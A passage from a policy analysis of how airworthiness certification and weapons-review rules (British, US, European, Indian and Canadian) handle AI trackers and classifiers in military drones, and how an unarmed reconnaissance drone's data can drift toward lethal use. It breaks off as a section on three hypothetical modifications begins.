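It is also getting harder to tell what an aircraft does from its equipment. *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez et al., 2026) lists features that can change without new hardware, including mission profiles, the way software combines sensor data, and the logic that enforces rules of engagement. An inspection of the wing would miss all of these changes. Updating an AI model may take only hours, on an aircraft bought to serve for decades.

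The airframe is also a hazard. If the reconnaissance drone weighs 100 kilograms and flies at 50 metres per second, it has 125 kilojoules of kinetic energy, about as much as a one-tonne car at 57 kilometres per hour. It could kill someone even if it carried no weapons. Airworthiness engineers already assess the risk that it will fall on people, but no list of banned equipment can include the aircraft itself. Aircraft and weapon are especially hard to separate in the Altius family. According to the *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, the Altius-600 takes exchangeable payloads of up to 3.2 kilograms. The munition versions mainly carry explosive warheads, and Anduril does not intend them to return.

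### Capability

A line drawn by capability depends on what the whole system can do, not just on what the drone carries today. Governments recently chose this approach in Geneva, through a group of governmental experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. The group adopted a report by consensus in early September 2026, according to a UN transcript of a later meeting. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries backed the text and describes it as a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

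The report's working characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems gives international talks a common starting point they had lacked. Shortly before the group adopted it, the chair said, "What matters is what a system is capable of doing", according to an automatic UN transcript. The chair explained that the characterisation does not depend on a system's primary function or the purpose of its design, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals of that kind.

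The relevant capability is the whole sequence from finding a target to attacking it. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) quotes the June 2026 draft, which describes a system that combines one or more weapons with "functionally integrated" technological components. These components can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator. The reconnaissance drone has no weapon, so by itself it does not fit this description, however well it tracks. A definition based on tracking alone would include the drone, but also rescue drones and much of the equipment that prevents collisions.

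The description fits a single armed drone much better than a network. Suppose the reconnaissance drone sends positions to an armed aircraft that attacks whatever coordinates it receives. Together they can identify, select and engage a target, though neither can alone. Whether the pair fits the description depends on how closely the two must be connected to be "functionally integrated". A purpose-built data link is probably enough, but a voice radio probably isn't, because a person has to listen and type in the coordinates.

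Negotiators have repeatedly changed this wording. The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), applied "functionally integrated" to the whole combination of weapons and components, while the June draft applied it to the components. According to a UN transcript of the talks, another delegation suggested referring to components that can do these things while "operating together". That phrase might more easily cover two aircraft from different makers that share data for one afternoon.

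States also argued over the list of functions. An earlier draft listed only selecting and engaging, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes whether to add "identify" as one of the most debated issues of that week's session. Because a system must be able to perform every function on the list, each addition narrows the category. If "identify" is added, a weapon that relies on a separate drone for identification falls outside the category unless the drone counts as part of the system. Just Security raises a similar concern about US policy, since autonomy may in future belong to a network of connected platforms rather than to any one weapon.

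### Authority to command

Rules about authority can apply to a decision wherever in a network it is made. The air force might allow the drone's operator to direct the camera, but only a designated commander to order an attack and only the crew of an armed aircraft to release a weapon. Under these rules, software could find and follow objects but could not choose one to attack. The US directive on autonomous weapons uses this approach when it reserves decisions for an operator. Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a human has to make those decisions.

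The rule works well for the reconnaissance drone when the problem is an unauthorised command. If the operator tries to order a strike, the artillery should refuse. But the operator may instead pass on a truck's position to the artillery commander, who may then order fire without anyone exceeding their powers. The commander is relying on a tracker that the authority approved for watching roads. Its error can reach twenty metres, and it may have switched to a different truck behind a barn. If nobody checks its output, the software determines who is hit, even though the commander formally decides to fire. The rule permits this drift toward lethality because it restricts commands but not the sharing of information.

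Authority also weakens as each person supervises more machines. Brose, an Anduril executive, told Defense Daily that the Pentagon needed to think "in thousands of systems" and described the aim as automating a mission from end to end "with human supervision". Under the same written rule, one operator could examine each of three proposed targets an hour, but probably not each of three hundred.

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee proposed to give such rules more substance. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft that would require systems to let operators supervise and stop them, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. These records would help investigators discover that a commander had relied on the wrong truck, but only after the attack. To prevent an unauthorised release, engineers need interlocks,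 which block an action until stated conditions are met.

### Declared use

The functions used for rescue and attack are so similar that declared use is the only one of these lines that separates the two directly. It is also the closest to existing certification, in which an authority approves a system for its intended function.

How well a declaration limits the drone's use depends largely on its wording. "Reconnaissance" is a poor declaration because armies have long used reconnaissance to find targets. "Observation of roads and search for downed aircrew, with no use of position data to aim weapons" is much better because it would make the artillery unit's use of the drone a clear breach. But the drone would fly exactly the same way before and after the breach. A commander could change its use with one order, perhaps without knowing that a declaration existed, and no senior policy official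 would have reviewed the new use, because the directive excludes unarmed platforms.

Suppliers can declare limits too, but their customers may not accept them. Liang reports that in January 2026 Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered a policy requiring vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The AI company Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions. The department's position has a democratic argument behind it, since elected governments, not companies, normally decide how armed forces fight. But under that position, a supplier's stated purpose for a component is a poor guide to how the military may later use it.

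### Weapons that doctrine keeps semi-autonomous

Anduril's Altius drone looks like an autonomous weapon when judged by its capability, but it is semi-autonomous when judged by its authority and declared use. Just Security reports that Altius drones running the Lattice software can recognise and track targets by themselves and coordinate as hunter-killer swarms. Anduril has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop", which means that a person supervises and can step in, but its chief executive said in 2023 that in practice a person must approve each engagement.

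The safety of this arrangement depends on what enforces the approval. Just Security attributes the limit on the Altius to "system design and standard operating procedure", but elsewhere describes some weapons as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". If the software cannot attack without a signal from the operator, removing the limit requires altering the software, and an authority can test whether the limit holds. If the limit exists only in a manual, a tired crew or an impatient commander can ignore it without altering the aircraft.

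The classification of some older weapons also depends on procedure. The Department of Defense (DoD) counts certain homing missiles as semi-autonomous even though they lock on to a target only after launch. The crew cannot confirm what the missile has locked on to, and instead follows tactics meant to "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets will be in view when the seeker, the missile's homing sensor, switches on. Such a missile will almost certainly hit the ship the crew chose if that ship is alone in open water, but in a crowded strait the seeker might in effect determine which ship is hit.

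The directive calls for acquisition guidance under which programmes document, before formal development and again before fielding, why a weapon's intended use exempts it from senior review. This makes it harder to change the declared use quietly, but the document records only how the weapon is meant to be used.

### How specific is a specific target group?

The more broadly "specific target group" is defined, the more a semi-autonomous weapon may choose for itself. Under the US directive, a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. The chair of the Geneva talks drew almost the same distinction, treating a group as specific if the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined it themselves. If they name only a category and the system chooses among its members, naming the category does not exempt the system from the chair's characterisation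 of autonomous weapons.

Neither account explains when a group stops counting as one. In Just Security's example of the scattered tank formation, a brigade launches the drone swarm 20 minutes after aerial reconnaissance detects the tanks, and the formation breaks up before the swarm reaches it. Just Security argues that searching for the individual tanks, even within a fixed area, could break the chain of human judgement behind the original choice. It also says the extent of the commander's responsibility would be unclear if the swarm then broke the law.

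The answer may depend on whether a reconnaissance drone has tracked the tanks. If it has tracked every tank since the commander selected the formation, the swarm can attack those same tanks, and the group is arguably still specific. If nothing has tracked them, the swarm has to choose tanks of the right kind in roughly the right place. This is a choice within a category, and both accounts exclude such a choice.

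A tracker's mistakes on an unarmed drone can therefore make the swarm partly autonomous in practice. Suppose the drone has a 95% chance of staying on the right tank each time it passes out of sight, and that each tank disappears five times. If the chances are independent, the drone will still be following the right vehicle in about 77% of cases (0.95⁵), or roughly eight tanks out of ten. The other two tracks may now belong to vehicles that nobody selected, and the swarm's operators might not know.

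### Should certification limit what a system can do?

Supporters of limiting capability have a good case. A commander can quickly change a declared use, and human authority can fail when a link breaks or a crew stops questioning its screens. In all these situations, an aircraft built without a function still lacks it. Capability also gives states something to discuss without trusting each other's intentions. Nigeria's delegation in Geneva supported wording along these lines as clear, functional and "technologically neutral", according to a UN transcript.

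Software complicates the argument because an update may be enough to add a missing function. It is also unclear how to treat a function that is present but switched off. If an Altius contains all the code for an autonomous attack but a setting disables it, a strict reading of "capable" would include the aircraft. A looser reading would let any maker escape the category by adding a switch. Limits on capability therefore need control over updates and settings, or they amount to declarations of how the aircraft will be used.

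The main objection to such limits is that they also remove useful and protective functions. A reconnaissance drone that cannot predict motion loses track of people when they move behind buildings and cannot estimate how close another aircraft will come. A drone that reports positions only to the nearest kilometre cannot help artillery, but it also cannot give a rescue helicopter in fog the precise position it needs. On armed aircraft, worse perception can itself be dangerous, because a weapon that cannot tell a bus from an armoured vehicle cannot abort its attack when a bus drives into its path.

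Some protective systems need the full sequence, through to engagement. US policy exempts from senior review certain supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles or vessels against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one. These weapons may select and engage objects but not people. In Geneva, Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that one paragraph of the text does not rule out autonomous functions within limits a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". But self-protection could mean either turning away from a missile or destroying the battery that launched it.

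The objection is strong against limits on detection, tracking and prediction, which almost every useful aircraft needs, but much weaker against limits on decision and release. The reconnaissance drone would lose little if it could not nominate targets on its own, had no release mechanism, and had no data link that a weapon could use directly. Rescue teams would still get their map positions. The air force would lose some time if it later wanted to use the drone in a strike, but that use would need its own approvals anyway. An operator could still pass on the coordinates by voice radio, so the unit that receives them needs its own rule against firing on data from a drone not approved for targeting.

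## What do airworthiness authorities ask of AI in military aircraft?

An airworthiness authority writes each requirement to control a particular hazard, such as a broken wing, an engine fire or a bomb that falls off during take-off. Its guidance on AI likewise deals mainly with the hazard of software that might fly the aircraft badly. The guidance's scope and wording determine whether it also covers an aircraft that flies well but attacks the wrong target.

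### Britain

Some of the most specific public guidance comes from the Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military flying. Its five-page notice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (2025), is about how to satisfy existing regulations when AI influences an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features.

Whether the tracker on the hypothetical reconnaissance drone falls within that scope depends on whether it controls the drone's flight or only its camera. If the drone turns by itself to keep a truck in view, the tracker influences the flight path, and engineers have to consider whether it could steer the drone into another aircraft. If the tracker only swivels the camera while an operator flies, the notice probably doesn't apply. In either case, following the wrong truck is a hazard under this guidance only if it makes the flight dangerous.

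The Military Aviation Authority attributes much of the difficulty with AI to the lack of low-level requirements. In conventional software, engineers break a broad requirement, such as holding altitude, into detailed ones, then write code for each and test the code against it. A learned tracker has no such detailed requirements, so nobody can show which of its parameters carry out which part of the broad requirement to stay on the marked truck. The authority considers the resulting risks hard to quantify and wants the safety case to include that uncertainty.

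For a certified aircraft, the applicant should raise a Military Certification Review Item, a document proposing how to assure something that the ordinary standards do not settle. The authority must agree to the proposal. For the tracker, it might set out the conditions of use, the tolerable error rate, and the evidence the authority would accept. The notice lists several outside sources that can help an applicant write one, including AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine learning, and guidance from EASA, the European Union's civil aviation regulator.

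For early applications, the authority also recommends training the model by a well-suited method, such as supervised learning on large, high-quality datasets, then freezing it and using it only within a defined operational design domain. Adaptive systems performing safety-related functions would bring "significant certification challenges" until engineers better understand how to assure them.

The notice's other main recommendation is to add safety monitors, built by traditional methods, that bound the behaviour of the whole system (an approach related to run-time assurance). If the tracker requests a 60-degree bank to follow a truck round a bend, a simple monitor could cap the bank at 30 degrees and block any turn that would take the drone out of its airspace. Tracker errors can then no longer cause a crash in that way, so the tracker becomes less critical and needs less supporting evidence.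 But a monitor can only limit what it can measure, and a drone following the wrong truck may bank at ordinary angles.

Where AI replaces existing software or a human decision, the authority suggests that it may be enough to show performance "globally at least equivalent" to that of what it replaces. A system could meet this standard overall and still perform worse in some conditions. Suppose pilots damage a drone in 2 of 900 landings by day and 8 of 100 at night, while a learned system, over the same number of landings, damages it 6 times by day and twice at night. Damaged landings fall from ten to eight, but the risk of damage by day triples. An image classifier could likewise improve on average but get worse at recognising one kind of civilian vehicle.

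### What JSP 936 adds

The notice brings in five ethical principles through JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's policy on dependable AI, which applies well beyond aviation. The principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The Military Aviation Authority asks for "appropriate consideration" of all five only where AI is likely to affect the airworthiness of the whole aircraft, as in propulsion, flight management and flight control.

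The notice then singles out reliability as particularly relevant to air safety. Developers must define performance targets for the context in which the system will operate, and show that it meets them with a confidence that matches the risk of failure. The notice does not apply the principle on harm to the question of who gets hurt when a targeting system errs, though it could have.

A less prominent reference to JSP 936 may do more to prevent drift. The authority recommends taking particular care to explain how developers will show that the system meets the intent of its users' high-level requirements. It expects a combination of hazard analysis, performance and data requirements, learning methods and testing. If users intend the drone to follow the truck the operator marked, the explanation should cover what happens when two similar trucks pass behind a barn. The developers would need training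 video of such cases and a limit on how often the tracker may switch from one truck to another.

### Uncertified drones and missing standards

Many military drones do not go through full certification. The Military Aviation Authority decides how closely to scrutinise these drones based on their technical characteristics, their intended use, and the risk to the lives of second parties (roughly, other people involved in the activity) and third parties (roughly, the general public). Applicants may estimate this risk with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, an international method for assessing whether a drone might hit someone on the ground or collide with another aircraft.

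This approach works well for assessing the danger of a falling drone, but poorly for assessing the effects of the information a drone sends. A two-kilogram drone over empty farmland poses little danger to anyone below it, so it could pass with light scrutiny even if an artillery unit later used its tracking data to fire on a village 20 kilometres away. The authority might notice this risk from the declared use if the declaration mentioned artillery.

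If an uncertified drone uses an adaptive system for a safety-related function, the authority expects a gap in the evidence. Other measures may have to make up for it, such as "safety net" architectures, manual overrides and kill switches. The drone's operators must still reduce the risk to life as far as is reasonably practicable, and to a tolerable level.

An applicant does not automatically fail if they can't show compliance because no suitable AI standard exists or the software is too unpredictable. The safety case must still set out the fundamental principles behind the regulations, with evidence from trials, testing and analysis. Operators must then monitor the system in service for counter-evidence, meaning signs that it is less safe than claimed. The authority accepts that no one can test AI in every foreseeable condition, so it regards testing as "no substitute" for a disciplined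 development process and wants developers to acknowledge and mitigate possible anomalous behaviour.

This is a considerable change from the Military Aviation Authority's earlier two-page notice, *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Safety Critical Systems* (2024). That notice covered only safety-critical systems that directly influenced flight path, propulsion or safety features. It did not mention review items, fixed models, conventional monitors or the special position of uncertified drones. Where compliance was impossible, it relied on rigorous trials, testing and evaluation, and did not mention monitoring in service.

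In 2024, the Military Aviation Authority also called AI "inherently non-deterministic" and promised that specific assurance standards would follow. The 2025 notice drops both the phrase and the promise, and refers applicants to guidance from other bodies. It was right to drop the phrase, because a frozen network normally gives the same answer to the same input, apart from small differences between processors. Its behaviour is hard to assure because no one can predict its answer to an untried input.

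### The United States

The Department of the Air Force requires designs to meet criteria appropriate to the type of aircraft and its intended use. Where applicable, these come from MIL-HDBK-516, the Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria*. The handbook itself is only guidance, so an aircraft programme and its airworthiness authority choose the relevant criteria, adapt them and write them into the certification basis for that aircraft.

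The US Air Force deals with AI through this adaptation, called tailoring. Its advisory AA-22-02, *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), groups neural networks and other learning algorithms as "complex functions" and warns that they typically do not meet all the handbook's expectations for verifying software.

Engineers commonly look for untested parts of a program by measuring how much of its code their tests have run. This works in conventional software because a rare condition usually has its own branch of code, which stays unused if no test triggers the condition. But a neural network processes every image with the same multiplications and additions, so testing it on a single picture of a truck can run almost all of the code without showing how the network would classify a tractor.

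Programme offices may therefore have to develop special architectures, along with tailored standards and ways of showing compliance. The US Air Force recommends that they consult its specialists early in development, but it does not supply the tailored criteria. For the reconnaissance drone, a tailored criterion might replace the code measurement with a requirement that the test images cover every combination of terrain, light and vehicle in the operational design domain.

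The advisory applies to AI that supports safety-critical functions, and the Air Force mentions mission-critical applications separately. The distinction matters for targeting because keeping the drone in the air is safety-critical, while picking out a truck is ordinarily part of the mission. The programme office for an armed drone might well classify weapon release as safety-critical, and could then treat the target-selection software as supporting that function. If it classified target selection as a mission function only, the advisory would not apply to that software.

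The US Air Force published a new version of the handbook, MIL-HDBK-516D, on 29 May 2026 after about three years of work (lesliehenry1, *USAF Publishes MIL-HDBK-516D, Airworthiness Certification Criteria*, an announcement from the consultancy Dayton Aerospace). Each entry now consists of a standard and a method of compliance. The method separates the checks that engineers must finish before flight testing from those that support operations or operational testing. It also sorts the checks into examination, analysis, demonstration and test.

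Dayton Aerospace's *Preparing for MIL-HDBK-516D* (2025), written a year before the handbook was published, predicted that the new version would remove most process requirements and give each standard a specific, measurable metric. Neither the forecast nor the announcement mentions AI or describes the new criteria for software and armament. If the forecast was right, the change could suit learned components, because a developer can measure a network's error rate much more easily than trace its parameters to requirements. It would also bring a risk, since tests can't cover everything, which is largely why authorities look at how developers build software. The British authority makes the same argument about AI. Dayton Aerospace expected sound engineering processes to remain essential, since they produce the evidence that an approval needs.

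The switch from version C of the handbook, dated 2014, to version D will be gradual. The consultancy expected existing contracts to stay with version C and new ones to adopt version D. AA-22-02 applies to all versions of the handbook, and Dayton Aerospace's *USAF Airworthiness Certification Library* lists AA-22-02 among the current documents.

### Europe

EASA certifies airliners for the whole European Union, but EU law excludes military and state aircraft from its remit. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart) explains that each country therefore regulates the airworthiness of its own military aircraft. Countries also regulate their own military drones, according to the European Defence Agency's *European Military Airworthiness Authorities Forum (MAWA)*. National control lets a government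 decide how much risk its forces will take in a war. At a conference in The Hague in October 2025, the European Defence Agency (2025) presented draft guidance on departing temporarily from peacetime airworthiness rules in a crisis. Under that guidance, declaring such a crisis is "a national sovereign decision".

Separate national systems make it harder to share aircraft, so European authorities have written common requirements that each country can adopt. Baines Simmons' *A common language for military airworthiness* describes them as adaptations of EASA's civil rules. In 2025, three national authorities used the common requirements to coordinate the paperwork for transferring F-16s to Ukraine and Romania.

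The technical criteria are in the European Defence Agency's *European Military Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2018), a 675-page handbook that follows the structure of MIL-HDBK-516C. Tailoring the criteria should preserve their intent, and may make the certification basis more demanding for military operations. An authority may not delete an applicable criterion, and must document why it finds any criterion inapplicable. It may adapt the criteria for a drone that its owners regard as expendable, but must still consider danger to people, property and the environment.

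For AI, the armed forces and their suppliers look to EASA's guidance, which so far covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that team with them (Level 2). An aircraft that chose and attacked targets without a person would be outside both levels. EASA describes the development of a learned component as a W, which de Cacqueray and colleagues explain as two consecutive V-shaped processes. In the first V, developers specify the component, collect data, train a model and verify it. In the second, they install the model on its real hardware and verify it again. This second check could catch rounding differences like those that reversed the results of simulated dogfights when identical networks ran on different processors.

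A joint committee of the European body EUROCAE and the American body SAE is writing a civil standard around this process. According to EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's work covers AI in both aircraft and ground systems. The standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, is still a draft, according to Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*. It initially focuses on supervised learning that ends before installation. Agents trained by reinforcement learning, such as those that learned head-on gun attacks in DARPA's simulated dogfights, are therefore outside that focus.

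De Cacqueray and colleagues at Airbus try out the process on a hypothetical aerial refuelling system. A network has to find the receiving aircraft in a camera image so that the tanker can guide its refuelling boom. The first requirements are broad, such as recognising F-15s and F-16s in clear and cloudy skies, over sea and desert. The engineers then refine the weather requirement into four lighting conditions: sunny morning, cloudy morning, sunny afternoon and cloudy afternoon.

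The data must reflect these conditions. Each lighting condition must account for a quarter of the images in the training set and in most of the test sets. In the same sets, 30% of images show only F-15s, 30% only F-16s, 30% both and 10% no receiving aircraft. No image may appear in more than one set, because a network could otherwise score well on a test by having been trained on the same images. Real photographs do not cover every condition, so the engineers generate the remaining images in a simulator. They also require that the component's errors have no more than minor effects on safety, which allows them to use the second-lowest of aviation's five levels of development rigour.

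The same method could reduce mistaken attacks. Engineers developing a truck classifier this way could require a large share of test images to show buses, ambulances and tractors, and separately limit how often the classifier mistakes each of them for a military vehicle. But the process only checks requirements that somebody has written. A classifier that met a requirement to find 95% of military trucks would pass even if it also labelled every tractor a military truck, unless another requirement limited false alarms. The classifier would also work equally well whether or not anyone had approved its use for attack.

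De Cacqueray and colleagues conclude that EASA's specifications may not be enough for military aircraft. They suggest future standards that address critical missions, robustness in combat and ethics. Capdevila Llompart had earlier proposed a NATO standardisation agreement. Their employer would have to satisfy any such standard, so it has practical knowledge of the gaps but also an interest in clear rules.

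### How much the word covers

"Airworthiness" has a narrower meaning in some countries than in others. In Australia, its meaning is narrow for weapons. DASA, the country's military aviation safety regulator, applies airworthiness standards to "stores" (the bombs, missiles, fuel tanks and other items that an aircraft carries) to ensure that adding a store does not interfere with safe flight. DASA's *A/SC Terminology, Definitions and Glossary* lists MIL-HDBK-516C as an approved standard for this work.

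India defines airworthiness much more broadly. Its military certification centre, CEMILAC, told the European Defence Agency's conference that military airworthiness is the continued capability of air systems and airborne stores to perform satisfactorily and "fulfill mission requirements", with acceptable safety and reliability. Under this definition, a missile that often misses is an airworthiness problem even if it never endangers the aircraft carrying it.

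CEMILAC also distinguishes technical from operational airworthiness. Operational airworthiness includes flying aircraft "in approved roles", with the correct mission equipment and under supervision. If an Indian artillery unit began to aim using tracks from a drone approved only for reconnaissance, it would arguably breach this requirement. The definition directly addresses a change of role, which the British and American guidance on AI does not. It still depends on someone noticing the change, and it does not ensure that an attack within an approved role hits the right target.

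### An airworthy aircraft and a wrong attack

A strike drone could meet every technical criterion described so far and still attack the wrong target. In this example, a frozen classifier, trained on images of the region, proposes targets, and an operator has to approve each attack. If the classifier labels a tractor with a long trailer as a rocket launcher, an operator with a few seconds to decide may accept the label. The drone then flies smoothly into position, the rack releases the missile on a valid command, and the missile arms at a safe distance and destroys the tractor.

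The attack violated no airworthiness criterion. The aircraft stayed within its limits, nothing triggered the monitors, and the weapon did what the operator commanded. The classifier may also have met its accuracy target, if that target allowed two errors in every hundred. The attack was an unintended engagement but not drift, because the drone was in its approved role.

The rules do address part of the problem, however, because they cover weapons as well as flight. The European Defence Agency's criteria include some for armament and lasers, and several of these are relevant to drift toward unintended lethal behaviour.

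| Criterion | Main hazard | Bearing on drift toward lethality |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical connections must not cause uncommanded jettison or other unsafe operation | A fault drops a weapon | Blocks accidental release, but not a mistaken command |
| A store must not arm until it has separated from the aircraft | An explosion on or beside the aircraft | No bearing on the choice of target |
| Designers should consider switch guards and interlocks, including a block on release on the ground | Injury to ground crew | Limits when a weapon can leave the aircraft |
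| Only the crew may control the operation and direction of a laser | Eye injuries and uncontrolled beams | Restricts software that points a laser by itself |
| Designers must deal with a lost link during an engagement | A weapon system in an unknown state | Forces a decision about what the system does without its operator |
| The aircraft's documents must list all cleared combinations of stores | Unsafe loading, flight or release | Exposes a munition that nobody approved |

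The last criterion covers improvised munitions. A technician who hangs a grenade under the reconnaissance drone creates a combination that is not on the list, and an inspector can see the breach. The criterion exists because an unfamiliar weight under the wing can impair an aircraft's handling, but it stops an unapproved weapon as effectively as a rule about lethality would.

The laser criterion covers more than its purpose suggests. Many guided bombs home in on a laser spot, so whoever directs the beam chooses where the bomb lands. Suppose the reconnaissance drone carried such a laser and the tracker kept the beam on the marked truck. An operator who chose the truck and could switch off the beam would probably count as controlling the beam's direction. If the tracker then locked on to a different truck behind a barn, the beam would point at something no crew member had selected. An authority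 that read the criterion strictly could object to the design for that reason. In practice, the recommended checks cover the beam's alignment, its pointing accuracy and what the crew can see on a display, so a tracker could pass them all while pointing the beam accurately at the wrong truck.

The criterion on lost links is weaker. It calls for designers to consider a system that goes into "a predetermined state and mode" when its link fails. That mode could be returning to base or searching for a new target. The designers would have to show that they had minimised or mitigated the hazards, but the criterion does not require a person to choose the target.

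A broader version of this counter-argument relies on risk to life. British duty holders, the officers legally accountable for an aircraft's safe operation, must keep that risk tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. A mistaken attack can kill a farmer just as a falling drone can, so there is a good case for counting both deaths. But the British presentation at the European Defence Agency's conference distinguishes the risks of operating an aircraft, which belong to duty holders, from the operational risks that commanders take when they use it. The risk of a mistaken attack appears to belong mainly to commanders.

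The counter-argument therefore holds for accidental release, unapproved munitions and, to some extent, lasers and lost links, but not for a well-formed command based on a wrong identification. Learned components are most likely to contribute to an attack in that last case.

Authorities could narrow this gap without new legislation. The European Defence Agency allows them to add their own criteria where an aircraft's unusual configuration raises safety questions that the handbook does not cover. An authority could require the drone's tracker to report a truck as lost whenever the track is uncertain, and forbid it from moving the operator's mark to another vehicle. Engineers could test these rules, which would protect people near an artillery target as well as search teams who depend on the tracks. The authority would first have to accept that harm caused by the drone's information is a safety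 matter.

Even then, a commander could override the limit, because British guidance allows for an "operational imperative" to exceed an aircraft's approved operating envelope. The duty holder's responsibility ends where the commander orders the aircraft beyond that envelope. The commander must be ready to justify the order afterwards, preferably with a risk analysis that others can audit.

Canada, whose representative also addressed the European Defence Agency's conference, has a more structured procedure. Engineers rate the severity and probability of the hazard and plan how to control it. The technical and operational airworthiness authorities must then agree, but command ultimately decides whether to accept the risk. One Canadian example is an uncertified door gun installed temporarily on a helicopter for a deployed operation. The procedure produces a record within 14 days and identifies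 who accepted the risk. It can establish whether the helicopter is safe enough to fly with the gun, but the rules of engagement determine whom the gunner may shoot.

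## When does a change require a new weapons approval or legal review?

Airworthiness rules leave most questions about targets to weapons policy. In the United States, the main policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in January 2023 to replace a 2012 version. Officials first establish whether the directive covers a new or modified system, and then whether an exemption applies. A system needs approval from senior officials only if it is covered and not exempt.

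### What the directive leaves out

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including armed aircraft that an operator flies from the ground. It excludes unarmed platforms, systems that are not weapon systems, cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions, and munitions that an operator guides by hand, for example with a laser.

One practical reason to exempt unarmed platforms is that three senior officials could not review every drone that inspects a runway. But targeting software can then mature for years on an unarmed aircraft before anyone has to judge it as part of a weapon. By then an air force may own hundreds of the aircraft and have crews who rely on them, so officials would probably find it harder to refuse permission to arm them.

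### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

The first senior review comes before formal development, which starts at Milestone B (the decision to begin full engineering work) for a major programme and after the preliminary design review for other programmes. The second review comes before fielding, or making the weapon available for operational use. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, but a unit taking a prototype on operations does.

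At the first review, officials have little more than a design to assess. They check that it includes protection against tampering and cyberattack, that the programme has a plan to test the weapon against realistic enemy action, and that lawyers have completed a preliminary review. By the second review, the programme must have shown that trained operators understand the controls and can switch functions on and off, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. It must also have a way to monitor changes in the weapon's environment, data inputs and use, and lawyers must have finished a full legal review.

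Four kinds of weapon are exempt from both reviews:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons, provided that nobody intends any of their modes to work autonomously.
2. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and vessels, against time-critical or massed attacks.
3. Supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations.
4. Autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as a jammer that cuts a hostile drone's radio link.

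Both exemptions for defensive weapons are limited to attacks on objects. The one for defending uncrewed vehicles is otherwise broader, because its wording does not require an attempted attack. A supervised drone that destroyed a radar truck to protect itself might qualify even if the truck's crew had done nothing yet. The drone counts as supervised only if its operators can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

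In cases of urgent military need, any of the officials who conduct the senior reviews may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive those reviews and their criteria. As worded, the waiver does not cover the directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review, so a weapon with a waiver should still go through both. The directive does not define urgent need or set an expiry date for waivers.

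Congress has gradually required more information about these decisions through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy law (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal 2026 requires the department to notify the defence committees within 30 days of each waiver. In an unclassified notice, which may have a classified annex, the department must identify the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. Basumallik and colleagues recommend also requiring an update whenever a waiver outlasts the estimate, since it could otherwise run for years without further scrutiny.

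### Changes that reopen an approval

A senior approval applies to a particular weapon for a particular purpose. A modified version needs two new reviews if it differs so substantially from the approved weapon that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The difference can be in its algorithms, missions, operating environments, or targets, or in the countermeasures its designers expect from an enemy.

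Suppose officials have approved an autonomous drone that hunts radar trucks in the desert. A new paint scheme changes nothing relevant to the review. A version that hunts supply trucks or operates in cities would probably need a new review, because its targets or environment would be different. It is less clear whether a retrained classifier would need one, because retraining changes the algorithm in one sense but doesn't change the drone's purpose.

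The directive sets no numerical threshold for a substantial difference. An internal working group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review when a military department or agency asks. The people who want an update may therefore be the first to decide whether the difference it makes is substantial.

The directive sets the right baseline for comparison, the weapon that officials approved rather than the version before the latest update. This matters for models that engineers retrain often. Suppose the rate at which a weapon mistakes buses for armoured vehicles rises by a fifth with each update. No single update looks substantial, but after eight of them the rate is more than four times the rate at approval (1.2⁸ ≈ 4.3). A programme that compared each version only with its predecessor would miss the cumulative increase.

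A change in how a weapon is used can require new approval, even if its engineering stays the same. Combatant commanders, who direct US forces in a region or a type of operation, must use each weapon consistently with its design, testing and approval. They need specific approval to use or modify an exempt weapon in a way that goes beyond its exemption. This is the closest the directive comes to a rule against drift toward lethality. Without that approval, a commander who switched on an autonomous mode in a drone exempt as semi-autonomous would break the rule, even if the code stayed the same. But the rule applies only to weapon systems, so it does not restrict new uses of unarmed drones.

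An enemy can also change the drone's operating environment. If the crews of the radar trucks start using decoys, the drone may attack the wrong objects even though its owners have not modified it. The list of five respects applies to modified versions of a weapon, so on a literal reading the decoys alone would not require a new senior approval. They should still lead to more testing, because the services must watch for changes in the operating environment that could cause unintended engagements.

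### Three changes to a reconnaissance drone

The hypothetical reconnaissance drone shows how the gates work in sequence. Suppose the air force modifies it three times over several years.

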